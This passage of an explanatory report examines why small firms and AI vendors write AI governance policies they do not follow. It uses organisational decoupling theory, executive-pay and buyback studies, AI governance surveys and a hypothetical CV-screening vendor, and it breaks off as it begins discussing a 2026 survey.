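# Gaps between written AI governance policies and actual practice in small and mid-sized firms and AI vendors

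## What does it mean for a written policy and actual practice to come apart?

An AI governance framework is the set of written rules, roles, assessments and records by which a firm says it controls how it builds, buys or uses artificial intelligence. A firm can have such a framework without working by it. Organisational sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting separation between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) and its daily work. They have studied it since the 1970s in schools, hospitals, railways and corporations.

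Small and mid-sized firms now write these frameworks too. The European Union defines such firms as having fewer than 250 employees and staying under a financial limit. Some are vendors, which sell AI systems or services built on them, and others are deployers, which use AI systems in their own work, usually after buying them from a vendor. Discussions of AI governance in these firms often fail to distinguish between having no policy, having a policy that nobody follows, and following a policy that does not achieve its purpose. A firm in the third situation may be working hard and keeping excellent records, so advising it to follow the policy would not help.

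### What a small firm writes down

The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire last updated in February 2026, gives a fair picture of what a firm's written AI governance contains. The central document is a use policy, which sets rules for AI work, helps staff judge whether AI suits a task, and assigns responsibilities. An inventory lists the AI systems the firm builds or uses. It can be a folder on a shared drive, but the firm has to state whether it covers all, most or only some of its systems. A risk assessment template prompts whoever fills it in to consider bias, privacy, misuse and damage to the firm's reputation, and to set the point at which the firm would stop using a system. A named owner deals with concerns that staff escalate. Test records show what the firm checked and when. For a firm that deploys a vendor's tool, they might include the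 vendor's bias audit, which tests whether the tool selects or scores people of different groups at different rates. An incident procedure tells employees, customers and outsiders how to report a failure and what happens next.

Small firms can copy much of this from outside models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that lists what an organisation's system for managing AI must contain, and outside bodies can certify firms against it. TechRepublic reported in *U.K. Government Introduces AI Self-Assessment Tool* that the British questionnaire draws on both of these and on the European Union's AI Act.

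All of these documents concern how a firm organises itself. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) states that officials designed the questionnaire to evaluate a firm's processes, not its AI products. Some questions are about written policy (whether the firm has an AI policy) and others are about practice (whether it monitors its systems for errors), but the firm answers both kinds itself. When officials raised the possibility of requiring government suppliers to complete the questionnaire, respondents to the consultation pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers. The government now plans narrower guidance for small firms.

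A hypothetical vendor with 40 employees sells a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score, which employers use to decide whom to interview. The vendor releases a new version every two weeks. Its policy requires a bias test before each release. The head of data science must compare the rates at which the tool passes men and women, file the result, and hold the release back if the lower rate is less than 80% of the higher one.

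### Meyer and Rowan's explanation

The standard explanation of how such a policy can diverge from practice comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). Field studies had repeatedly found people breaking rules, managers leaving decisions unimplemented, and inspection systems too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan therefore argued against the view, dating back to Max Weber, that organisations have formal structures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently. If formal structures did not coordinate the work, their spread through modern society needed another explanation.

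Meyer and Rowan traced the formal structure of organisations to widely shared ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. They called these ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted as the rational way to do things, whatever their effect in a particular case. The word does not imply that the ideas are false. Organisations grow by building the elements these ideas call for into their own structure.

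An organisation benefits from having the expected offices and policies whether or not they work, because they make it look legitimate, and legitimacy brings customers, funding and protection from blame. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the econometric forecast that nobody in the firm reads or believes, which reassures investors and, after a failure, lets managers show that they acted prudently. A written bias-testing rule helps the CV-screening vendor in a similar way when an employer's purchasing department sends a questionnaire.

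These structures then conflict with the work itself. General rules fit particular cases badly, and spending that earns outside approval does not help get the product out. Because the rules come from different sources, they can also contradict each other. At the vendor, a bias test may take three days out of a two-week release cycle. The test also requires data on which applicants are women, but a privacy rule in the same framework forbids staff to collect that information.

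An organisation in this position has several honest options, but Meyer and Rowan thought each had a drawback. It can refuse the outside rule and lose the support that came with it. It can cut itself off from outsiders, who will soon notice that it cannot deal with them. It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it wanted, or promise to reform, which concedes that the present structure is no good. Decoupling avoids these drawbacks by leaving the policy as it is while the work follows practical needs. Managers delegate the awkward part to professionals and do not monitor it. Goals become vague or easy to satisfy, so that hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and data on results quietly disappear.

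Two further habits keep the arrangement stable. First, people avoid close inspection, since it would only put the inconsistency on record. Second, they assume good faith, each trusting that the others are doing their jobs properly. The vendor's chief executive assumes that the head of data science runs the tests, and the customers assume that the chief executive would know if they weren't run. Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also prefer to take credentials at face value, because inspections are disruptive.

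Meyer and Rowan did not think all organisations were equally prone to this gap. Where buyers can easily judge the output, the market forces an organisation to keep its formal structure and actual work aligned. Their example was the car, which customers and governments can inspect one at a time. Where output is hard to appraise, as in schooling, people have to rely on confidence instead of inspection. An AI vendor plausibly fits both cases. An employer notices within the hour if the CV tool crashes, but cannot tell from one round of hiring whether the tool marks women down. On Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, then, the vendor's practice should stay close to its rules about uptime and diverge from its rules about fairness.

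The 1977 paper was a theoretical argument with illustrations, and it ended by proposing studies, many of which have since been done. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviewed four decades of these studies and found the basic claim well supported. In one case, Swedish Rail adopted a radical reform that its own managers expected to cause near chaos, and the trains ran much as before. In another, corporations' share prices rose when they adopted a practice that investors approved of, whether or not they then implemented it, which directly supports the idea that firms can benefit from appearance alone.

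Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, objected that Meyer and Rowan's theory is inconsistent because it treats structures as both taken for granted and kept only for show. People who take a structure for granted as necessary will act on it, so those who keep it only for show evidently see it as merely respectable. The objection seems right, and it is useful in practice. A bias-testing rule that the vendor's engineers believe in but never find time for differs from one they regard as decoration, although the missing test records look the same from outside. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, questioned the theory's assumption that those who promote a practice expect organisations to take it seriously. They argued that policymakers often promote rituals while silently expecting everyone to understand them as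 rituals.

### Two kinds of gap

For most of this history, "decoupling" meant having a written rule that people did not carry out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) called this a policy-practice gap and argued that the usual meaning of decoupling hid a second kind, the means-ends gap, in which the organisation carries out the rule but the rule does not serve its stated purpose. They considered this second kind more common and more consequential. Outsiders increasingly demand accountability and transparency, they reasoned, so an empty policy is harder to sustain than it was in 1977, and organisations respond by doing what their policies require. In many areas, though, nobody can say whether the required activity produces the intended result. Organisations then build up internal systems to monitor the activity, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources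 from their main goals.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) counted both kinds of gap among non-profit organisations around San Francisco. It drew on interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen organisations, about half of which had annual budgets below $200,000. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and 80 leaders discussed theirs in enough detail to classify. In 24 of these cases the plan went unused, and some leaders could not find it or could not recall what it contained. In 49 cases planning had become a routine part of the work, but the leaders did not know for certain whether it helped them achieve their mission.

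These figures call for some caution because they rest on what leaders told interviewers, and two researchers classifying the same interviews agreed on how an organisation used its plan 74% of the time. The larger group also fits the definition of a means-ends gap only loosely. Not knowing whether a practice works is weaker evidence of a gap than knowing that it fails, and planning may well have helped some of the 49. Still, the study shows that small organisations under similar pressure can end up in either condition, and that plans go unused for different reasons. Some leaders had never wanted a plan, while the head of an infertility support group had wanted one but then found there was no money to hire the people it called for.

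Closing the gap between policy and practice can reveal another gap, between means and ends. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes how increased monitoring leads an organisation to implement in earnest what it had adopted for show, and only then does it discover that the goal remains out of reach. One of the review's examples is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. Wijen (2014), writing on sustainability standards, argued that where causes are tangled and local practices vary, the rigid rules that force people to comply also take away the discretion they need to reach the goal, so closing the policy-practice gap can widen the means-ends gap. This argument is theoretical, and a rule could presumably be strict about requiring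 a test while leaving some discretion over how it is done.

### The same vendor in five conditions

Suppose the CV-screening vendor adopted its policy in January. An engineer ran the bias test for the first four releases and then moved to another project. Nobody decided to stop testing, but the remaining 22 releases of the year went out untested. This is a policy-practice gap because the testing stopped while the policy stayed on the website, the template stayed in the folder, and the head of data science remained the named owner.

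Now suppose instead that the vendor tests all 26 releases and every one passes. The test counts how many applicants score above 50 out of 100. In the test data, 68% of men and 62% of women do, and 62 divided by 68 is 0.91, which is above the policy's minimum of 0.80. But employers interview only the highest scorers, and at the cut-off they use, 11% of men and 8% of women get through. That ratio is 0.73, so by the vendor's own standard the release should not have gone out. This is a means-ends gap, because the staff followed the rule and recorded the results truthfully, but women still lost interviews in the way the rule was meant to prevent.

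A vendor with no policy is in neither condition, because it has no written rule for its practice to fall short of. It could behave worse than the first two firms, or better if, for example, a conscientious engineer checks every release out of habit but writes nothing down.

Delay is harder to distinguish from decoupling. Firms normally need some time to carry out a rule after adopting it. If the vendor needs until April to assemble test data and then tests every release, the three-month gap between its policy and practice is not a problem. Decoupling is a lasting gap, but the definition doesn't specify how long it must last. A sensible way to tell them apart is to check whether the firm set a date, gave someone the time to meet it, and noticed when it passed. A firm that has promised for two years to start testing next quarter is using that promise to keep its policy respectable.

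Fraud differs from decoupling in what people know and say. Scholars disagree about how intentional decoupling is. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as describing a deliberate disconnection, and noted that organisations which practise it risk exposure "as frauds". Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith which hold such an organisation together are "in no way fraudulent". *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations, and found that when parts of a firm responded to outside pressure locally, without coordination across the firm, the response could be intentional or could emerge without being planned. Defining decoupling as intentional would therefore leave out many real cases.

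When a vendor gives a customer false information about its practices, it may be making an honest mistake or deceiving the customer, depending on what its staff know. For example, a customer asks whether every release undergoes a bias test, and a salesperson looks up the policy and answers yes. The answer is false, but the salesperson believes it. If the head of data science reads the reply, knows that testing stopped in the spring and lets it go out anyway, the firm is deceiving its customer. The deception is even clearer if someone fills in results for tests that nobody ran.

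An outsider could ask the vendor for the policy, the records of the last ten releases, and a new test on the applicants whom customers actually scored. The five versions of the vendor would respond as follows.

| Condition | The policy | Records for the last ten releases | A fresh test at customers' real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | None, or an engineer's private notes | Could pass or fail |
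| Delay, now over | Yes | Ten | Could pass or fail |
| Policy-practice gap | Yes | None | Could pass or fail |
| Means-ends gap | Yes | Ten, all passes | Fails |
| Fraud | Yes | Ten, some of them invented | Could pass or fail |

Asking for the policy identifies only firms that never wrote one. Asking for test records also identifies firms that stopped testing, but a firm that runs the wrong test or invents its results can still provide a complete file.

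## Why would a small firm or a vendor write a policy it does not follow?

The CV-screening vendor's customers cannot easily find out whether it tests its releases. That helps explain how a gap between policy and practice can last, but not why the vendor wrote a testing rule and then stopped following it. There are four main explanations. Vague laws may reward firms for having the right documents. Leaders may benefit from announcing a policy whether or not the firm follows it. Firms may mean what they write and then run short of people and money. Or customers may ask for policies without checking them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a free testing tool would help a firm that is short of engineers, but not one whose founder only wanted the announcement.

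### Vague law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. According to the podcast episode *Organizations and Law*, by Talking About Organizations, Edelman argued in a 1992 article that employers have to work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures and is weakly enforced. They respond by creating offices, posts and procedures that show attention to the law. If one of these survives a legal challenge, other employers copy it.

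In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors studied one such procedure, the internal grievance procedure. Employers came to believe that it would shield them from liability, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Some courts then began to treat having a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort to comply, although others still held employers liable. Edelman expanded this account in *Working Law* (2016), arguing that employers' own ideas of compliance shape the law meant to control them. She called this the endogeneity of law.

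In the legal scholar Ari Waldman's account of privacy law, vague statutes and rules about process let companies' lawyers, consultants and compliance experts decide what the law means. Without specific requirements to enforce, regulators increasingly accept a firm's internal structures as evidence of compliance, and may eventually treat having those structures as compliance itself. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, draws on this account to argue that the same could happen with AI policy.

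A vendor with 40 employees probably has no compliance department to interpret the law. It is more likely to copy a template from a consultant or a larger firm, along with someone else's idea of what the law requires. If Edelman's explanation is right, firms should write similar policies soon after a new law appears, and those policies should be strongest on things an inspector can see, such as a named owner. The explanation works less well when a vendor writes a policy even though no AI law applies to it. It also explains why the policy exists better than why the tests are missing, since a firm could set up a visible procedure and use it.

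### Leaders who gain from the announcement

*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) measured what a firm could gain by announcing a policy it did not carry out. In the 1980s, investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend more on results. Many large American companies then announced long-term incentive plans, which would give executives shares or cash if the company met profit targets over three to six years. The plans made pay less certain, so chief executives had reason to dislike them. A board could adopt a plan and then make no awards under it.

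The study covered 408 large and medium-sized companies and 197 plans adopted between 1985 and 1991. For 102 of the plans, the company announced no awards. Westphal and Zajac compared each company's share returns with those of companies of similar risk over the two days ending when it mailed the announcement of its plan to shareholders. Companies that used their plans gained 1.85% more than expected, and companies that did not gained 2.13%. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not meaningful. The wording of the announcement made more difference. Among companies that did not use their plans, those that presented the plan as a way to align executives with shareholders gained 2.83%, against 1.37% for the rest.

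Every company in the sample that made awards announced them together with the plan, and none of the 102 unused plans came into use during the years studied. This is evidence against the explanation that investors simply expected the awards to come later. The gain for the unused plans also lasted, and still stood at 1.96% over the following year. Westphal and Zajac did not assume that investors could have known how often companies left such plans unused.

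The unused plans also protected chief executives from other reforms. Investors were pressing companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. By the study's estimates, adopting a plan and not using it cut the odds that a company would separate them in a given year by a little more than half.

In a second study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) examined 412 large and medium-sized American firms to find out which ones failed to buy back their own shares after announcing that they would. Companies bought fewer of the promised shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance because most directors had joined after the chief executive took office. They also bought fewer when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own buybacks or pay plans, which suggests that boards learned the practice from one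 another.

The chief executive's power had only a small effect, however. Companies with a plan bought on average 9% of the available shares in a year, and a typical difference in power (one standard deviation) changed that by only about 0.4 percentage points. A company can also leave a buyback unfinished without acting in bad faith, because the announcement allows it to buy shares but does not oblige it to.

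If leaders profit from announcements because outsiders cannot see whether they follow through, letting outsiders see should change leaders' behaviour. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tested this after American regulators began requiring companies to report their actual share repurchases every quarter. For 365 programmes announced in 2004, companies completed an average of 80.3% of the planned purchases within 20 months. The average before the rule was 62.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures came from estimates and voluntary disclosures, and the later ones from mandatory reports. Simkovic considered other explanations for the increase and rejected them.

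Most small AI firms have no public shareholders, but a founder seeking investment may use an AI ethics policy to reassure investors who cannot check whether the firm follows it. Venture investors often sit on several start-ups' boards. If the practice spreads through them as it does in the research on shared directors, start-ups with an investor in common should have similar unused policies.

The finding about powerful chief executives is harder to apply to founders, who often control their firms more completely than any chief executive in these studies. That control makes it easy for them to either ignore a policy or enforce it, so the outcome depends mostly on what the founder wants.

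### Too few people and too little money

A firm can also write a policy in good faith and then find that it cannot follow it. For their 2021 paper *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people at the kinds of organisations that most research on AI developers had overlooked, including start-ups, non-technology companies and public bodies. The interviewees faced many of the same technical and ethical difficulties as developers at the largest technology companies, but they had less money and no in-house research teams to consult, and some worked for organisations at real risk of failing. These constraints forced trade-offs, such as between improving a model's performance and saving resources.

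Lack of capacity is a natural explanation for the vendor whose engineer tested four releases and then moved to another project. The infertility support group that could not afford to carry out its strategic plan was in a similar position. If capacity is the problem, a firm is likely to neglect the rules that take the most staff time, whether or not outsiders can see them, and to resume testing once it hires someone or finds a cheaper method. Staff are also likely to talk openly about the gap, at least among themselves, because nobody benefits from it.

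Seventeen interviews can show how shortages affect the work, but not how often they cause firms to neglect a policy. People asked why they skipped a test also have an incentive to blame a lack of time. A staff shortage explains why the testing stopped, but not why the firm promised to test every release. If it knew it could not, it could have promised to test every fourth one.

*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by Winecoff and Watkins, helps explain why firms promise more than they deliver. It draws on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI start-ups. Many of them cared about scientific rigour, but the outsiders they depended on often lacked the technical knowledge to appreciate it or were more interested in business results. The entrepreneurs therefore exaggerated in their marketing about AI while trying to preserve their standards inside the firm.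 A shortage of staff alone does not explain the gap between their claims and their practice.

### Customers who ask and do not check

A vendor may write its policy mainly for the purchasing departments of large customers. Before signing a contract, the customer sends a questionnaire with questions such as whether the vendor has an AI policy, who is responsible for it and whether the vendor tests for bias. The vendor can lose the sale by giving a wrong answer, and it usually needs only a document or the word "yes" to give a right one.

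The customer's staff may have little reason to look further. A purchasing officer has to show that the company asked suitable questions, and a completed questionnaire does that. Checking the answers would require access to the vendor's records and someone who understands bias testing, and the manager who wants the tool would resent the delay. If the tool is later found to discriminate, the officer can produce the questionnaire. The unread econometric forecast that Meyer and Rowan describe protected managers in the same way.

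For AI vendors, this explanation rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. It predicts that a vendor's practice will depend on what evidence its customers request. A vendor will provide a policy if customers ask for one, but if an important customer starts asking for the results of the last ten tests, the vendor will start testing, perhaps only the version that customer uses.

### Talk and action in firms of different sizes

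*Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wickert, Scherer and Spence, 2016) concludes that small firms are not the worst offenders, although all four explanations might suggest that they are, since small firms have fewer specialists and attract less scrutiny. The paper is about corporate social responsibility, meaning what firms do for workers, communities and the environment beyond their legal duties. It distinguishes "talk", meaning documents and the management of a firm's image, from "walk", meaning putting policies and procedures into effect. Its argument is theoretical and depends on how much talk and walk each cost relative to the size of the firm.

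A firm with 40 employees that spends 60 working days on a social responsibility report uses about 0.7% of its staff time for the year, assuming 220 working days per person. A company with 40,000 employees could spend 100 times as many days and use only 0.07%. It probably also has a communications department that knows how to write such a report, and it is visible enough for campaigners and journalists to demand one.

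Acting on a policy, by contrast, is easier for a small firm than for a large one, because coordination takes more effort as the number of people and units grows. If a small firm decides to stop buying from suppliers with unsafe factories, the owner tells the two people who do the buying. A large company has to rewrite its procedures, train purchasing staff in dozens of countries, settle disputes between divisions and check whether staff have changed what they do.

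Wickert and colleagues therefore expected large firms to claim more than they do, which they called an implementation gap, and small firms to leave some of what they do unreported, which they called a communication gap. In this report's terms, a large firm is more likely to have a policy-practice gap, while a small one is more likely to have a good practice and no written policy, like the vendor whose engineer checks every release out of habit.

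*Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of Swiss companies by largely the same researchers, provides some evidence for this. It compared multinationals with small and mid-sized firms and found that the smaller ones were not necessarily less advanced in organising their social responsibility. It suggested that several features of small firms make such practices easier to put into effect. The study was qualitative, so it can support the proposed mechanism but cannot establish how common the pattern is.

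### A small vendor with a large customer

The argument about cost probably applies to a small deployer that nobody questions. If a firm of 30 accountants agrees never to paste clients' records into a public chatbot, the partners can explain the rule at one meeting and notice when someone breaks it. They have little reason to write it down, and a survey that counts written policies would miss the rule.

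A vendor's position is different because customer questionnaires make written claims about its policies easier to produce and more valuable. The customer supplies the headings, a template or chatbot can supply most of the text, and the vendor can reuse its answers. If the first questionnaire takes three days and each later one takes a day, answering ten customers a year takes 12 days. Each answer helps to win a contract, whereas a small firm that publishes a report on its social responsibility may gain nothing.

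The bias test, by contrast, takes a small vendor 78 days a year, at three days for each of 26 releases. That is about a third of one engineer's working time. Hardly any of it goes to coordination, the cost on which Wickert and colleagues based their argument. The engineer and the head of data science can agree on the test in an afternoon, but running it takes 78 days whether the vendor employs 40 people or 40,000. With these figures, action takes more than six times as much time as talk, and the small firm's advantage disappears.

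It disappears only for some rules, though. The same vendor can still easily enforce a rule that staff must report a customer's complaint to the head of data science on the day it arrives. A small vendor under pressure from customers is therefore likely to follow its conduct rules fairly well but fall behind on testing, monitoring and record-keeping. A large vendor is likely to show roughly the opposite pattern, with specialists who run the tests and staff in distant offices who have never heard of the complaints rule.

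Customer questionnaires can also prompt a vendor that already tests out of habit to write the procedure down, which makes the testing more likely to continue after the engineer who does it leaves.

### Can an unfulfilled promise still be useful?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued that a gap between words and deeds is not always a failure, because announcing an ideal can help to bring it about. The ideal gives an organisation's members something to work towards, and it gives employees and critics a standard to hold the organisation to. If firms could speak only about what they had already achieved, they would have less reason to aim higher. On this view, an engineer at the CV-screening vendor could now cite the published policy to demand three days for testing.

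The pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied are hard to reconcile with this view. No company in the sample went on to use a plan it had left unused at the start, and adopting such a plan made another reform less likely. In the buyback study, companies that had left a pay plan unused were also more likely to leave a buyback unfulfilled later. Announcements seem to have taken the place of action in these companies. The evidence has limits, because the people who would have had to carry out the pay plans often had the most to lose from them, unlike an engineer who wants to test for bias.

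Questionnaire answers are also a poor place to state aspirations. Nobody can hold a firm to a promise they have not seen, and the vendor's answer may go only to the customer's purchasing department, so the vendor's engineers may never learn what the sales team promised. A customer who asks whether the vendor tests every release is also asking about current practice. Answering "yes" is false if the testing has stopped, whereas "We plan to test every release from June" states an aspiration that someone can check in June. The objection therefore applies only to ambitions that a firm openly states as ambitions, and whether such commitments then change conduct depends on conditions that need separate study.

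### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true of the same firm. A founder may write a policy because a customer asked for one, intend to follow it, lose the engineer who ran the tests, and then find that nobody notices that the tests have stopped. But each explanation leaves different evidence, as the table shows for the CV-screening vendor.

| Explanation | When the policy appears | What the firm neglects | What would restart the testing |
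|---|---|---|---|
| Vague law | Soon after a law or official guidance | Whatever inspectors do not look for | A legal rule that specifies the test, with enforcement |
| Gain from the announcement | Before a funding round or after public criticism | Whatever restricts the leaders | Publication of the results |
| Lack of capacity | At any time, often at the urging of staff | Whatever takes the most staff time | Another engineer or a cheaper test |
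| Customers who do not check | When a large customer's questionnaire arrives | Whatever customers accept without evidence | A customer who asks for the test records |

The dates are the easiest evidence to collect but the weakest, because a law, a funding round and a first large customer can all arrive in the same year. A better test is to see what happens when only one condition changes, as Simkovic did with the disclosure rule. If a vendor gets software that cuts its bias test from three days to an hour and still doesn't run the test, lack of staff was not the main reason.

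An outsider who cannot wait for such a change can compare how the vendor treats rules that take a lot of work with how it treats rules that take little. Suppose its policy also requires someone to record the date and version number of each release, which takes a minute. If the vendor keeps this record but has stopped testing, it seems to be short of engineers. If it does neither, a shortage of engineers cannot be the whole explanation.

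## What do surveys show about small and mid-sized firms?

To measure a policy-practice gap, researchers would have to ask each firm what its policy requires and whether staff did it the last time the rule applied. AI governance surveys rarely include both questions, though two come close. In one, AI start-ups reported whether they had ethical principles and whether acting on them had ever meant giving something up. In the other, Australian organisations rated their own performance and reported which practices they had carried out. Most other surveys count policies, roles and training separately. Readers then subtract one count from another, but the difference does not measure the gap.

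### Principles that cost something

For *Ethical AI Development*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed founders, chief technical officers and other executives at 225 AI start-ups around the world between January and March 2021. The firms had 36 employees on average. The researchers asked, "Does your firm have a set of ethical AI principles?" They asked firms that did whether those principles had ever led them to turn down business, stop using some of their training data or dismiss an employee.

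The main analysis covers 160 of the start-ups. Of these, 93 had principles and 58 did not. Among the 93 with principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed someone. More than half of the 93 had done at least one of these.

Giving up revenue is good evidence that a firm takes its policy seriously, but it does not show that the firm follows the policy routinely. The CV-screening vendor could refuse to sell to a police force and still skip its bias tests. The absence of a costly decision also does not show that a firm ignores its principles, since a start-up that predicts crop yields may never have faced a conflict with them. Bessen and colleagues also caution that firms might have made some of these decisions anyway.

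About 75% of start-ups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. The larger start-ups also reported dropping data and dismissing people more often. But when the study adjusted for other differences between the firms, having fewer than 11 employees had no statistically significant effect on any of the three costly actions.

Relationships with outsiders were more closely linked to action. Start-ups that obtained data through a technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Those that had experience complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data. This is some evidence against the idea that outsiders only get firms to produce documents. However,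 the survey cannot show whether the relationships or the ethical practices came first, and technology companies may prefer partners that already take ethics seriously.

Only 6% of the start-ups that Bessen and colleagues contacted replied. The researchers corrected for differences in age and location between firms that replied and those that did not, but that correction cannot rule out that founders who care about ethics were more willing to answer questions about it.

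### Confidence and practice in Australia

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) is more recent and covers deployers as well as developers. The research firm ran the online survey in April and May 2025, with sponsorship from the Australian government's National AI Centre. The 418 respondents helped decide AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Ninety-seven of them worked in organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

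Respondents answered the question "How would you rate your organisation's performance regarding the use of AI?" by scoring a list of areas out of 10. They also reported which of 45 specific practices their organisation had carried out. For human control over AI systems, 58% gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10, but only 23% had introduced specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act on their own. Fifth Quadrant presents the 35-point difference as a gap between confidence and implementation.

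That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Another practice on the list, a mechanism that lets a person intervene in the AI's decisions, is closer to what respondents were rating, and 37% had one. Using that figure reduces the gap to 21 points, which still suggests considerable overconfidence.

People may rate their organisations less generously when they want advice, because they have less reason to exaggerate. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 organisations that completed an online version of the Index to get a tailored report. Their average score for practices was 44 out of 100, almost the same as the 43 in the main survey. But they rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, while respondents to the main survey rated their ability to build a responsible AI system at 7.4. The two questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

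Small organisations scored slightly lower on the Index, with those with 20 to 99 employees averaging 40 points and those with 1,000 or more averaging 47. The score is a poor measure of practice, because an organisation earns half the points for a practice it only plans to adopt. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50, enough for Fifth Quadrant to classify it as "Implementing".

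The three most common practices among small organisations were writing best-practice guidelines (42%), running an internal communications programme (41%) and providing for human intervention in critical decisions (39%). Among the largest organisations, the most common was keeping full documentation of how they develop their AI (57%). This was not among the small organisations' top three, so at most 39% of them did it, at least 18 points below the largest organisations. This fits the earlier argument that small firms find it easier to set rules of conduct than to keep records. However, the sample had only 97 organisations, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points even if the sample were random.

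### Where the 75% and the 36% come from

Articles about AI governance often state that 75% of firms have an AI use policy but only 36% of small firms have anyone in charge of AI governance. Both figures come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), which collected 351 responses between February and May 2025. Gradient Flow recruited respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising. Pacific AI, which calls itself "the healthcare AI governance company" in its press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), sponsored the survey. About a third of respondents worked in "small" organisations, defined as those with up to 500 employees, which is twice the European Union's limit for small and mid-sized firms.

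The 75% covers organisations of all sizes. Among small ones, 55% had a policy setting out permitted and forbidden uses of AI. The gap between policy and practice is 19 points when both figures are for small firms (55% and 36%), compared with 39 points when the 75% is used, so about half of the apparent gap comes from the difference between large and small firms. Small organisations were also less likely to have incident playbooks, which are written plans for what to do when an AI system fails (36%, against 54% overall), or to provide annual training in the safe use of AI (41%, against 65%).

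Dataversity's *There's an AI Governance Divide* cites several of these figures as evidence of a "clear disconnect between policy and practice". It also misreports Gradient Flow's finding that 48% of organisations monitor the AI systems they have in use. Dataversity reports that 48% do not, and that the number drops to 9% among small firms, which would mean that small firms are more likely to monitor their systems than organisations overall.

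The 9% is doubtful in any case. Gradient Flow gives it as the share of small companies that monitor their systems, but later in the same publication gives that share as 29%, without explaining the difference. The data-security company Kiteworks used the lower figure in a blog post, *AI Governance Gap* (2025), and wrote that 91% of small companies were playing Russian roulette with their data.

### Why two percentages do not measure a gap

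Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 75 have an AI policy and 60 have an incident playbook. Between 15 and 40 firms then have a policy but no playbook. The number is 15 if every firm with a playbook also has a policy. It is higher if some firms have a playbook but no policy, for instance because their security team wrote the playbook. If all 25 firms without a policy have a playbook, only 35 of the 75 firms with a policy have one, and the other 40 do not.

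| Firms out of 100 | Smallest possible overlap problem | Largest possible overlap problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and playbook | 60 | 35 |
| Policy, no playbook | 15 | 40 |
| Playbook, no policy | 0 | 25 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |

Both columns fit the same two survey results. In general, if *P*% of firms have a policy and *B*% have a playbook, the percentage with a policy but no playbook is at least *P* − *B* (or zero, if *B* is larger) and at most the smaller of *P* and 100 − *B*.

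In the Gradient Flow survey, 75% of all organisations reported having a policy and 54% a playbook, so between 21% and 46% had a policy but no playbook. Among small organisations, the figures were 55% and 36%, so between 19% and 55% had a policy but no playbook. That means anywhere from about a third to all of the small organisations with a policy could lack a playbook. Gradient Flow could find the exact share by counting the respondents who reported having a policy but no playbook.

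Even an exact count would not measure a gap between policy and practice, because a policy does not have to require a playbook. A firm without a playbook may be following its policy if that policy only forbids staff to put customers' data into public chatbots.

In the Australian Index, 67% of organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, and 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, so at least 46% used vendors' systems without having checked such claims. Some may have thought the question did not apply to them, since it referred to systems whose inner workings customers cannot fully see. Even so, the result suggests that many customers do not verify vendors' claims.

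### Asking about the gap directly

Asking people whether their governance works can avoid this arithmetic. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the AAA-ICDR Institute, summarises a survey that took this approach. The institute is part of the American Arbitration Association, a provider of dispute-resolution services. The respondents were 500 senior lawyers, technology leaders and other executives at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million, so nearly all of these organisations are too large to count as small or mid-sized.

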